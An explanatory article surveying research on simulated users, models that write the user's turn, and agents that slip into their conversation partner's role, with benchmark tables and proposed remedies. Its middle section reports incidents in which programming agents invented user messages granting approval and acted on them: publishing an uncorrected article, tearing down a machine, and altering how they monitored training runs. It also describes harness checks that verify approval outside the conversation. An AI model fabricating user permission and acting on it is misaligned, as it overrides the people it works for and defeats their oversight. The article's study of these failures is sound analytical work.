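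Even when the simulator is fine-tuned on real conversations, the assistant could learn to exploit its unrealistic behavior. The simulator learned how people responded to older versions of ChatGPT, so it may behave unrealistically if training makes the assistant's replies unlike anything in that data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or retraining the simulator on fresh data. With short simulations, though, the assistant may not learn strategies that take longer to work.

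The evidence for fine-tuned simulators is also limited in range. The simulator's training data, the assistant's training tasks and WildBench all came from WildChat, and everything was in English. Suh and colleagues tested outside WildChat only in their study with people, which covered only writing with a 3B assistant.

### Harder users and more realistic users

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) extends the comparison to agents that use tools. It reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the customer. Small Qwen models without special training made the tasks too hard, lowering the success rate by about 15 points. With models trained to simulate users, the success rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with real people. The 63.6% figure matches the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues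 reported for τ-bench earlier that year. If it comes from their study, part of the gap could reflect a better agent rather than easier customers.

Phan and colleagues built a 9B user simulator by training a Qwen model on users' messages and the users' explanations of why they sent them. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 common habits of real users, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a clarifying question. Across eight environments, agents trained against this simulator did better than those trained against GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. This supports using realistic simulators for training, although the agents were tested with simulators rather than people.

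Making the simulated user more difficult is not enough by itself. Bao and colleagues kept a cooperative simulated customer but replaced some of its sentences with "inaudible" before they reached the agent. The customer didn't know which sentences had been replaced. The table shows success rates for a 4B agent on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench, clear customer (%) | τ²-bench, 40% hidden (%) | ToolWOZ, clear customer (%) | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden (%) |
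|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Clear | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% of sentences hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with the harder simulated customer didn't make the agent better at serving such customers, and on τ²-bench it lowered the agent's success with customers who were clear. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often when a reply left something out, but barely changed its success rate.

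GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, but a conversation can fail because an important date happened to be hidden, even if the agent then responded sensibly. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task required and what was still missing before each action. They could then compare turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation and reward the better ones. With hidden sentences in both training and testing, this method raised a 2B agent's success on ToolWOZ from 72.0% to 76.8%. Agents trained this way with clear customers also served the harder customers at least as well as agents trained on hidden sentences with ordinary GRPO.

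## When an ordinary assistant writes the user's next message

A model that simulates a user normally has special training or a prompt describing the person it should play. An ordinary assistant can write a user's message without either if a program puts a user label after the assistant's answer and keeps sampling. Researchers do this on purpose to see what a model predicts users will write. Something similar seems to happen by accident in programming agents, some of which have approved their own proposals in the user's name.

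### Adding a user label after the answer

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar and colleagues use this method to test what they call interaction awareness, a model's grasp of how a user might react to its answer. If q is the user's question and a is the assistant's answer, the next message u comes from the same network:

u ~ P( · | q, a, user label)

The model gets no instruction to act as a user. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges whether u is a genuine follow-up, meaning that it refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation, and also assigns u to a category. The table illustrates the categories with made-up messages from the passenger with the cancelled flight, after the assistant says they can ask for a full refund. The percentages come from the study's own questions, which covered maths, science and following instructions.

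| What the model writes as the user | Example | Qwen3.5 (%) | gpt-oss (%) | GLM-4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original question again | "The airline cancelled my flight to Lisbon. Can I get my money back?" | 78.5 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| The assistant's answer again, or more of it | "You can ask the airline for a full refund." | 0.0 | 70.2 | 23.0 |
| A plan for answering | "First, analyze the request: the user wants a refund." | 0.4 | 6.8 | 43.0 |
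| A fragment or nothing | "The" | 16.6 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Malformed text | Part of a formatting marker | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| An unrelated task | "Write a poem about eucalyptus trees." | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A plausible follow-up | "How long will the refund take?" | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The message count in the Qwen column matches two models, probably the 27- and 397-billion-parameter versions, so the column may not represent the whole family.

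Each model family typically fails in its own way. Qwen3.5-27B correctly worked out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, then copied the question character for character as the user's next message. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved a problem about fibre for a robe, then checked under the user label whether its answer had the required format. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 wrote a résumé for a school leaver and followed it with a "thinking process" for writing one. In one of its rare successes, it wrote two cover letters and then complained as the user, "The concise version is too long."

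To check the judge, Shekkizhar and colleagues had AI researchers rate some of the messages without seeing its verdicts. The researchers agreed with the judge 90.5% of the time on whether a message was a genuine follow-up, but only 58.5% of the time on its exact category, so the division between repeating the assistant and planning an answer is rough. The share of messages counted as genuine also depends on the judge. On a set of health conversations, a smaller judge had counted 21.2% of gpt-oss-120b's messages as genuine, while GPT-5.4-mini counted 4.8%.

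### Results for eleven models

The researchers mostly used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. They also sampled at several temperatures. At temperature T, the probability of choosing token x is:

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y P(y)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches 0. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to a word that starts a copy of the question and 30% to one that starts a real follow-up. Sampling at T = 1 produces the follow-up 30% of the time. At T = 0.3, this drops to about 6%, and greedy decoding never produces it.

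The table shows how many GSM8K maths problems each model solved and how often it wrote a genuine follow-up after those problems and after the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond.

| Model | GSM8K solved (%) | Follow-ups, GSM8K, greedy (%) | Follow-ups, GSM8K, T = 1 (%) | Follow-ups, GPQA, greedy (%) | Follow-ups, GPQA, T = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
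| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.9 | 1.4 | – | 20.7 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.7 | – |
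| GLM-4.7 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 | 35.4 |

The share of maths problems solved rises from 41.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 96.8% for the largest, but under greedy decoding none of the models writes a follow-up to more than 1% of those problems. Qwen3.5-27B could write follow-ups, but it was more likely to copy the question. It never wrote a follow-up to a maths problem under greedy decoding, but did so 22% of the time when sampled at T = 1.

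The Qwen results show no steady trend with model size in either direction, whereas Naous and colleagues found in 2025 that better assistants made worse simulated users. At T = 1, the 122B model did write fewer follow-ups than the 0.8B model on both sets of questions.

The gpt-oss models' high GPQA scores call for some caution. In one case the judge counted as genuine, the assistant had started going through a list of chemical compounds, and gpt-oss-120b continued under the user label with "We need to decide if" one of them was chiral. The message meets the definition because it builds on the conversation, but it reads like the assistant still working on the problem. Some of these models' other follow-ups may be similar.

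The low scores on maths problems also lack a human baseline. A person who gets a correct answer may leave or ask about something else, and the judge counts an unrelated question as a failure, though these made up only about 1% of the messages. Most of the failures were either copies of earlier text or assistant-style reasoning, which people would rarely send.

### Changing the end of the answer

If a model takes the assistant's answer into account when it writes the user's next message, changing the answer should change that message. Shekkizhar and colleagues cut a quarter of the tokens or 25 tokens, whichever was more, from the end of the answer. Separately, they added a general question such as "What do you think?" to the end of answers on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The first four columns of figures show the rates of genuine follow-ups. The last column shows how many user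 messages changed at all when the answer ended with a question.

| Model | GSM8K, full answer (%) | GSM8K, shortened answer (%) | IFBench, original answer (%) | IFBench, question added (%) | IFBench, messages changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 40.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 97.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 24.2 | 1.3 | 25.7 | 99.0 |
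| GLM-4.7 | 1.0 | 55.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 99.0 |

GLM-4.7 had the largest gain from shortened answers. After a complete answer about a farmer's egg sales, it wrote a plan in the user's turn. When the answer broke off mid-line, it wrote "Complete your answer." Adding a question to the end of an answer could also help. After a poem with "What do you think?" added at the end, GLM-4.7 praised the poem but pointed out that the request had been for at least 350 words.

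The question added at the end changed nearly all of GLM-4.7's messages but rarely helped it write a genuine follow-up. Qwen3.5-27B's messages seldom changed because it mostly kept copying the question.

Some of the gains from shortened answers may come from models continuing the assistant's unfinished reasoning, which the judge can count as a follow-up, as the chemistry example shows. This is a particular concern for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, where shortening the answer raised its rate from 20.7% to 65.7%. The figures for unchanged answers are also inconsistent. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, the rate is 20.7% in the paper's main results but 1.0% in the comparison with shortened answers. Such discrepancies are far too small to explain the jump in GLM-4.7's maths results, but the smaller differences are less certain.

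### Awareness of the user or lack of practice

A model could do badly on this test either because it cannot predict how users react or because, under the usual loss mask, it was never trained to write under the user label.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to raise the follow-up rate by training Qwen3.5-2B with the CollabLLM method, which rewards replies that help a conversation succeed over several turns. They turned 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 multi-turn training examples. They trained one copy of the model on these conversations and another through reinforcement learning. Both methods trained the model only on the assistant's side.

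| Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K solved (%) | Follow-ups, IFBench (%) | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond (%) | Follow-ups, HealthBench (%) | Follow-ups, Coval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 36.7 | 19.4 |
| After training on examples | 40.3 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 45.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.5 | 29.0 |

On IFBench and GPQA Diamond, the model wrote the answers as well as the user's messages. Training may have made these answers easier to follow up, for instance by making the model end them with a question. This can't explain the gains on HealthBench and Coval, which consist of existing conversations with fixed answers. Those gains were smaller but still substantial, at about 18 and 26 percentage points after training on examples and about 10 points on each after reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on examples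 also made the model much worse at maths, so the model trained this way may write follow-ups partly because its habits were disrupted in general.

These results show that a model can get better at writing the user's turn without being trained on it, so the low scores don't come only from the mask. But they don't show that the original model was unaware of users either. Before this training, Qwen3.5-2B already wrote genuine follow-ups to 36.7% of the health conversations but to almost none of the benchmark questions, so the kind of conversation matters a great deal.

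Shekkizhar and colleagues consider other explanations. Developers may have trained the models mostly on conversations with one question and one answer, in which case the user label would usually introduce a new question. This explanation is strongest if the models were trained to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's, but the researchers had no access to the training data. A model may also treat the end of the assistant's turn as the end of the conversation. The Qwen models share a template, yet their greedy rates range from 0% to 14.7%, so the template alone can't explain the behavior, though the models could have learned different habits from it.

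The researchers acknowledge that their test measures what a model writes, not what it represents internally. An assistant may also use an expectation about the user without writing the user's message. For example, if it asks the passenger whether a later flight would be acceptable, it has anticipated a likely objection in its own turn. The test is best understood as a measure of a model's default behaviour under an unfamiliar label. Running it on base models would help show whether post-training removed the ability to write follow-ups or did not elicit it.

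### Messages that the user never sent

OpenAI reported an accidental case in speech in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak. In rare instances during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI added a separate classifier that checked whether the output still matched the approved voice. Such a check can catch the wrong speaker even if every role label is correct. Written text has no comparable signal, and in 2026 users of programming agents began to report invented user messages.

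Many of the reports concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands for its users. Gareth Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two incidents from January. In one, Dwyer asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It found five real mistakes, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the article uncorrected. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

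In the second incident, the agent had searched for cheap flights but missed some routes. It asked whether to run the search again and then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" It added, in Dwyer's name, that Dwyer would check the missing routes manually. The consequences were minor in both cases, and Dwyer got the article corrected.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects further examples. In one from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save a version of the code), answered its own question, and treated the answer as the user's approval.

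*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the problem in sessions where two users had left Claude Code to monitor the training of AI models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the training, and it did. The users saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

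A reader of the post described another case, in which Claude had offered to commit some code and update a file of instructions. A notice then appeared that a helper agent had finished an experiment, and Claude wrote "Yes, please commit", along with a detailed request to change a default setting. The reader interrupted and told Claude that the message was not theirs. Claude agreed to disregard it and said it had made no changes.

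Three of these messages answered a question the assistant had just asked, which may help explain why they were convincing when the open models in the follow-up test usually wrote poor user messages. Adding a question raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate from 1.3% to 25.7%. Programming agents also write instructions to other agents, which may give them practice in a role like the user's. Selection probably contributes too, since people are more likely to report a convincing message that caused trouble than a meaningless fragment.

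A non-exhaustive search found no measured rate for these incidents. A rate can't be calculated from the reports because nobody knows how many conversations went normally. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months, and suggests that people notice it mainly when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

One LessWrong commenter worried that a model could start inventing permission to cheat while appearing obedient. For example, it could write a user message that allows it to skip a test, then skip the test. Some of the reported messages did make the agent's work easier, such as the one that ended the flight search. But users often approve proposals or accept incomplete results, so a model that only predicted a likely reply would produce the same messages. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether invented users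 give permission more often than real users do in the same situations.

### Harness or model

Dwyer initially blamed the harness. On this view, Claude Code sends some of the model's internal reasoning back to it under the user label. This would explain why Claude so confidently attributes the message to the user, since the message is labeled that way in its context. It would also make the error fairly easy to fix, because the harness can identify which messages came from the keyboard.

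The model might instead keep writing after its reply should have ended. It might open a new turn under the user label, which the harness should catch. Or it might write the user's message as ordinary text within its own turn, perhaps after the word "Human:", which is easier to miss.

The raw tokens would distinguish these cases. An investigator would need both the model's exact output and the next request that the harness sent to it:

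| What went wrong | The model's output | The harness's next request |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabelled the model's text | "Please deploy" in the reasoning or the reply, with no change of speaker | "Please deploy" under the user label |
| The model opened a user turn and the harness failed to stop it | An end-of-turn token, a user label, then "Please deploy" | Depends on how the harness stored the output |
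| The model wrote a user's message inside its own turn | "Please deploy", perhaps after "Human:" | "Please deploy" under the assistant label |

In the last case, the label correctly identifies the assistant as the writer, so the model makes a second error if it later attributes the sentence to the user. Why models write in the user's name and whether they recognize their own earlier messages are separate questions.

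The public reports don't include such logs, and users may not be able to produce them. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, explained that transcripts stored on a user's computer can lack the model's raw reasoning when a setting hides it. A user who found "Please deploy" in the visible conversation could not then tell whether it first appeared in the reasoning.

The wording of the messages suggests that the model wrote them. A labelling error can attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker, but it doesn't explain why Claude would write as a user, thanking itself for a flight search and promising to check the other routes by hand. In the LessWrong reader's example, the transcript also marks "Yes, please commit" with the symbol for Claude's output, not the one for typed input. This suggests that the harness displayed the message as Claude's, but it doesn't prove which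 label the harness sent to the model.

Users have reported similar behaviour in other software. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a complaint on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, describes invented user messages that Cursor's agent treated as real input. After Dwyer's second article drew wide attention, readers reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer updated the article to say that these reports cast doubt on the harness explanation, and that the problem seems more common when a conversation approaches the model's length limit. Different programs could have similar bugs, but a tendency in the models is the simpler explanation.

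The harness may still contribute to the error. In the LessWrong reader's example, the notice about the helper agent arrived just after Claude had asked a question, where the user's answer would normally appear. If a harness puts such notices in user messages, as Qwen's template does with tool results, the model receives a user turn with no answer and may write the answer itself.

A change Anthropic made to Claude Code fits this explanation. According to the mid-2026 release notes for version 2.1.205, notifications about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said this was to keep Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The notes confirm that invented approvals were a concern, but don't give their cause or frequency. Although the fix is in the harness, it works by giving the model clearer information, which would be an odd remedy if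 the harness had merely mislabelled the model's reasoning.

It can be hard to tell a fault in a model from a fault in the software around it. In another report, on problems with Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic traced forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices to a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from its context. To users, this could easily have looked like a worse model. Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

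The most plausible explanation is therefore that the model writes the invented messages, while the harness sometimes makes them more likely and fails to stop them. There is too little evidence to say how often the model or the harness is responsible, and different incidents may have different causes.

### Checking approval outside the conversation

A harness can limit the damage without settling the dispute by recording where each message came from instead of relying on the model to work this out. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of releases from May to July, describes several such changes. A message from another Claude Code session no longer carries the user's permission. Scheduled tasks can give the agent work, but they can't approve a pending action when the agent is in the mode that runs with fewer interruptions. Instructions from one agent to another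 don't count as human approval either.

With rules like these, the effect of "Yes, go ahead" depends on whether it came from the user, another program or the model itself. The model can still treat an invented approval as genuine, but the text alone can't pass a check that requires the user to act.

This protection works only where the harness asks for approval. Dwyer had been running Claude and other agents with the permission checks switched off, so an invented "Please deploy" was enough to publish the article.

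## When a model takes on its conversation partner's role

A programming agent that writes "Please deploy" in its user's name is inventing someone else's message. A model can also write its own turn as if it were the person it is talking to. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues measured this in *Am I Me or You?* (2021), before today's chat assistants existed. They studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that they had trained further on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game.

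The model received a setting, the names of both characters and a description of its own character. Playing a guest who meets a thief in a barn, it wrote, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" For the word naming its role, it gave "thief" a probability of 39% and "guest" 23%. People who chatted with the model marked 6.45% of its messages as showing a mistaken identity, and 35.1% of conversations contained at least one such message. When people played the characters, the figures were 1.34% of messages and about 5% of conversations.

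### Remedies from 2021

BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, so it lost the description of its character as a conversation went on. But a version that could read 1,024 tokens, enough for the description and the whole conversation, was no better at keeping to its role. Shuster and colleagues mapped the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In their example, the ordinary model attended mostly to words that also appeared in its reply and hardly at all to the characters' names.

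The researchers also trained a separate classifier to identify the speaker of a message. Given the setting, the conversation so far and the new message, it picked the right speaker out of 427 characters 89.3% of the time. Another version could identify the speaker from an unfinished message. For "Hey there Mermaid!", its confidence that the sea witch was speaking rose from 55% to almost 100% at the word "Mermaid".

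They used the classifiers in two ways. In re-ranking, the chatbot writes several candidate replies and the program sends the one that best fits the right character. The program can also apply the classifier to a few tokens while the chatbot is still writing. In unlikelihood training, the classifier identifies words that sound like the wrong character, and training makes them less likely. The penalty for such a token x is:

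−log(1 − P(x))

It is close to zero when the model considers the token unlikely and grows as the model becomes more confident in it.

A third remedy changed the network so that, before producing each token, the model attended a second time to the names, the setting and its character's description, without the conversation. The table shows how often people noticed a mistaken identity in 100 conversations with each model.

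| Model | Messages (%) | Conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 6.45 | 35.1 |
| Long context | 7.35 | 38.4 |
| Short context, re-ranking of finished replies | 5.56 | 34.7 |
| Short context, re-ranking during writing too | 4.27 | 33.7 |
| Unlikelihood training on the worst token | 7.13 | 39.4 |
| Unlikelihood training on all wrong tokens | 10.51 | 43.0 |
| Training to identify the speaker as well | 10.00 | 49.0 |
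| Short context, renewed attention | 4.82 | 28.4 |
| Long context, renewed attention | 4.00 | 23.8 |
| Short context, renewed attention and re-ranking | 2.23 | 14.7 |

With so few conversations, the small differences could be due to chance, including the one between the short and long contexts. The improvement from combining renewed attention with re-ranking is much larger. Renewed attention seems to work because it singles out the character. When the extra step also covered the conversation, the long-context model's messages fitted its character no better than before, according to the classifier.

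Unlikelihood training backfired, and Shuster and colleagues suspect this was because it penalized some words but left many others that express the same mistaken identity. Training the chatbot to identify the speaker also failed to fix the problem. It learned to pick the right character about 87% of the time, so a network can contain information about who is speaking without using it when it writes.

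### Two assistants in one conversation

Modern chat models have role labels to help them, but the labels assume that an assistant is talking to a user. If two agents talk to each other, the program between them usually presents each agent's own messages to it under the assistant label and its partner's under the user label. Suppose the passenger with the cancelled flight sends an agent to negotiate with the airline's agent:

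| Message | Writer | Label in the passenger's agent's context | Label in the airline's agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My client has to be in Lisbon by Friday. What can you offer?" | Passenger's agent | assistant | user |
| "We have a seat on Thursday for an extra €40." | Airline's agent | user | assistant |
| "You cancelled the flight, so please waive the €40." | Passenger's agent | assistant | user |

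The airline's agent is in a familiar position because a customer asks for something under the user label and it helps under the assistant label. The passenger's agent also speaks under the assistant label, where post-training taught it to serve, but it has to ask, compare and refuse. If it slips, it may start confirming the Thursday seat as though it worked for the airline. Simulated users also fall back into assisting, but here the assistant's role is the same as the conversation partner's.

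Developers met this problem early. In CAMEL, a framework from 2023, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reproduces its prompts, which tell both agents "Never flip roles!" and tell the second never to give instructions. *Under the Surface* (2024) describes a simple check for flips in these conversations. The first agent should start its messages with "Instruction:" and the second with "Solution:", so a program can look for the wrong word. This works only when agents follow the format, so it can't detect a customer who starts talking like a seller in a conversation without these labels.

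### Relabelling a shared history

The program can make the problem worse by giving both agents the same history with the same speaker labels. For example, the history might label the passenger's agent "user" and the airline's agent "assistant". The passenger's agent then has to write its next message as the assistant, but all the earlier assistant messages are the airline's. If it continues in the same voice, it will speak for the airline.

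Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a framework for generating conversations between a client with a given persona and a responder, avoid this by storing each message with its writer's name instead of a chat label. Before an agent writes, the program relabels the history from that agent's point of view. For agent i and a message by speaker s:

label = SELF if s = i, and PARTNER otherwise

The words and their order stay the same. The airline's offer becomes PARTNER for the passenger's agent and SELF for the airline's agent.

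To test the method, they compared it with an ordinary shared history while keeping the models, personas and settings the same. Human reviewers looked for conversations in which either agent took on the other's role at least once. With the ordinary history, these were the rates:

| Client model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini (%) | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Responder: Qwen-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
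| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 63 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Qwen-Plus | 9 | 33 | 19 |

With relabelling, the reviewers found no such conversations in any of the nine pairings. In one conversation with the ordinary history, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asked how to simplify it. In its next message, the client asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it offered the responder emotional support, and the responder thanked it.

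A model judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations. Most of these flags are probably false alarms, but there is little evidence about how often the judge raises them. Its published accuracy figures imply that people had found echoing in about 86% of the conversations used to check it, so only about 14% could have produced a false alarm.

Relabelling had a smaller effect on the persona. During the conversations, Luo and Laban repeatedly asked the client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, and measured how far its answers drifted from those it gave at the start. Relabelling reduced this drift in eight of nine comparisons, but did not reliably change it for DeepSeek's answers about motivation. An agent can therefore stay in the client's role while its persona gradually changes somewhat.

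### Echoing between customers and sellers

*Echoing*, the largest study of the problem, appeared in November 2025 and was revised in March 2026. Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 customer agents, some of which used the same model at different reasoning settings, with three sellers. These 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations, mainly about hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. The agents had private and partly conflicting goals. For example, a hotel customer earned one point for each dollar it stayed under its $150 budget, while the hotel's agent earned a tenth of a point for each extra dollar of profit.

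GPT-4o judged whether an agent had echoed its partner, meaning that it had written something that suited the partner's role better than its own. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models. Across the three kinds of negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 64% to 73%, while GPT-5 had rates of 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. The small Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 11.5%, lower than many larger models, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

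Reasoning before each message helped only a little. The average rate was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others, and it was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. One customer running on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was looking for 100,000 battery cells. When the supplier's agent couldn't find them in its catalogue, the customer wrote, "Great news—we can meet your requirements", and offered to sell the cells for $320,000.

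Customers echoed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to post-training, in which models mostly practise serving people. The comparison is uneven, though, because the customers included 22 versions of varying quality, while the sellers were three models chosen partly for their low echoing rates. A fairer test would have the same models play both sides equally often.

Echoing was much rarer overall in medical consultations between a doctor's agent and a patient's agent, possibly because the difference in authority and knowledge is clearer. But Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of these consultations, far more than in its negotiations. A patient played by Gemini 2.5 Flash began to interpret its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might be poorly controlled.

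On average, the first echo came at turn 7.6. Models that rarely echoed did so earlier, around turn 3 or 4. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a developer who checked only for completed transactions would miss the problem. The researchers looked for echoing only in these completed conversations, so the 93% figure doesn't show whether agents that echo complete as many transactions as agents that don't.

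### What the rates measure

GPT-4o judged which conversations contained echoing, and Shekkizhar and colleagues checked its judgments against those of human reviewers. They chose roughly equal numbers of conversations that GPT-4o had flagged and cleared, and the reviewers agreed with it 91.1% of the time. The reviewers confirmed about 87% of the flagged conversations, and the published figures imply that they found echoing in about 4% of the cleared ones. If those error rates applied to every model, a measured rate of 5% would mean a corrected rate of about 9%, and 70% would mean about 62%, so the large gap between models would remain.

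The measured rate also depends on the judge. In a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of conversations, while three other judges flagged between 38.3% and 46.2%. The researchers conclude that their rates may be too low, but correcting GPT-4o's 28.0% with the error rates from their human check gives about 27%. The other judges probably raised more false alarms or used a broader definition of echoing. However, the human reviewers had the same instructions as the judge, so any flaw in those instructions would have affected both.

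The agents' prompts may also have encouraged some of the echoing. The simplest hotel customer prompt begins "You are a customer agent", which could also describe a customer service worker. All three versions of the customer prompt include the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", although a guest sets neither. The hotel agent's prompt has a similar line, where it makes more sense. The clearest customer prompt specifies that the customer is booking for itself and has no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed at a high rate with this kind of prompt, so unclear wording can't explain all of the echoing. But the researchers didn't test the hotel customer without the misleading line about pricing and room assignments.

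It's also unclear how much echoing harms the agent's client. In a car sale, the dealer offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer, talking like a dealer, said it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, so the customer paid $1,000 less than the dealer had first asked. In another conversation, the customer clearly lost its role when it copied the hotel's confirmation and wrote that it looked forward to "welcoming" Mr. Smith, the name it had given as its own. But it had already booked the room for $140, so the mistake didn't affect the price.

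Many echoes may come this late. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, only about two turns past the average point where echoing began. The researchers report that the value of deals varied widely within the same setup, but that doesn't show that echoing caused the variation. Comparing the customer's score in otherwise similar conversations with and without echoing would give a better estimate of the harm.

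### Possible causes

Confusing labels are one cause, since relabelling made such a large difference in SPASM, but they can't be the only one. The agents in *Echoing* still echoed even though their labels were consistent from each agent's point of view. Each agent had its own version of the conversation, and the published code treats an agent's own messages as assistant messages. The zero rate in SPASM may also be partly due to its responder, which was told to talk like an ordinary person and avoid structured advice. That gave the client fewer examples of assistant-like behaviour to copy.

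Assistant training is another likely cause. Reasoning traces from Shekkizhar and colleagues show customer agents trying to be useful to the seller. One Gemini 2.5 Pro customer planned to give details "back to the user to keep things flowing", apparently meaning the hotel's agent. In their traces, the agents rarely checked whether a message suited their role, which may be why more reasoning didn't help. Such traces are weak evidence about causes, however, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for a reply it would have written anyway.

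Agents can influence each other even when both keep their roles. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models argue for or against controversial proposals for 20 turns. Each model tended towards a characteristic style when it debated a copy of itself. When different models debated, their styles moved towards each other, but some models shifted more than others. Claude 4.5 Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

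This influence can start with a single message. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* that a version of Llama trained to reason used hedging phrases in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself, compared with 16% to 20% of its replies to versions of Llama with other post-training. These results don't measure echoing, because a debater can adopt its opponent's style and still argue its own side. But they make it plausible that a feedback loop could form, in which one agent makes a small slip and the other imitates it.

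The agent's instructions may also lose influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models strayed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds, close to when echoing typically begins. The proposed explanation is that the growing conversation takes attention away from the system message. BlenderBot had a similar problem: a longer context kept the character's description available but didn't make the model use it. The attention explanation doesn't account for why GPT-5's rare echoes came early.

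### Keeping agents in their roles

The most successful remedy in *Echoing* was to require each agent to state its role before every message. The reply had two fields:

| Field | What the passenger's agent might write |
|---|---|
| Role | "Agent negotiating for a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled" |
| Message | "Please waive the €40." |

The program passed only the message to the other agent. With this format, the echoing rate was 9%. The role field probably helps because the agent has to describe its job just before it writes, much as renewed attention brought BlenderBot back to its character.

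The 9% figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models, in 24 configurations. Shekkizhar and colleagues couldn't test the Gemini 2.5 models because those models didn't support this format together with tools. Since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate, comparing 9% with the average for all models would exaggerate the improvement.

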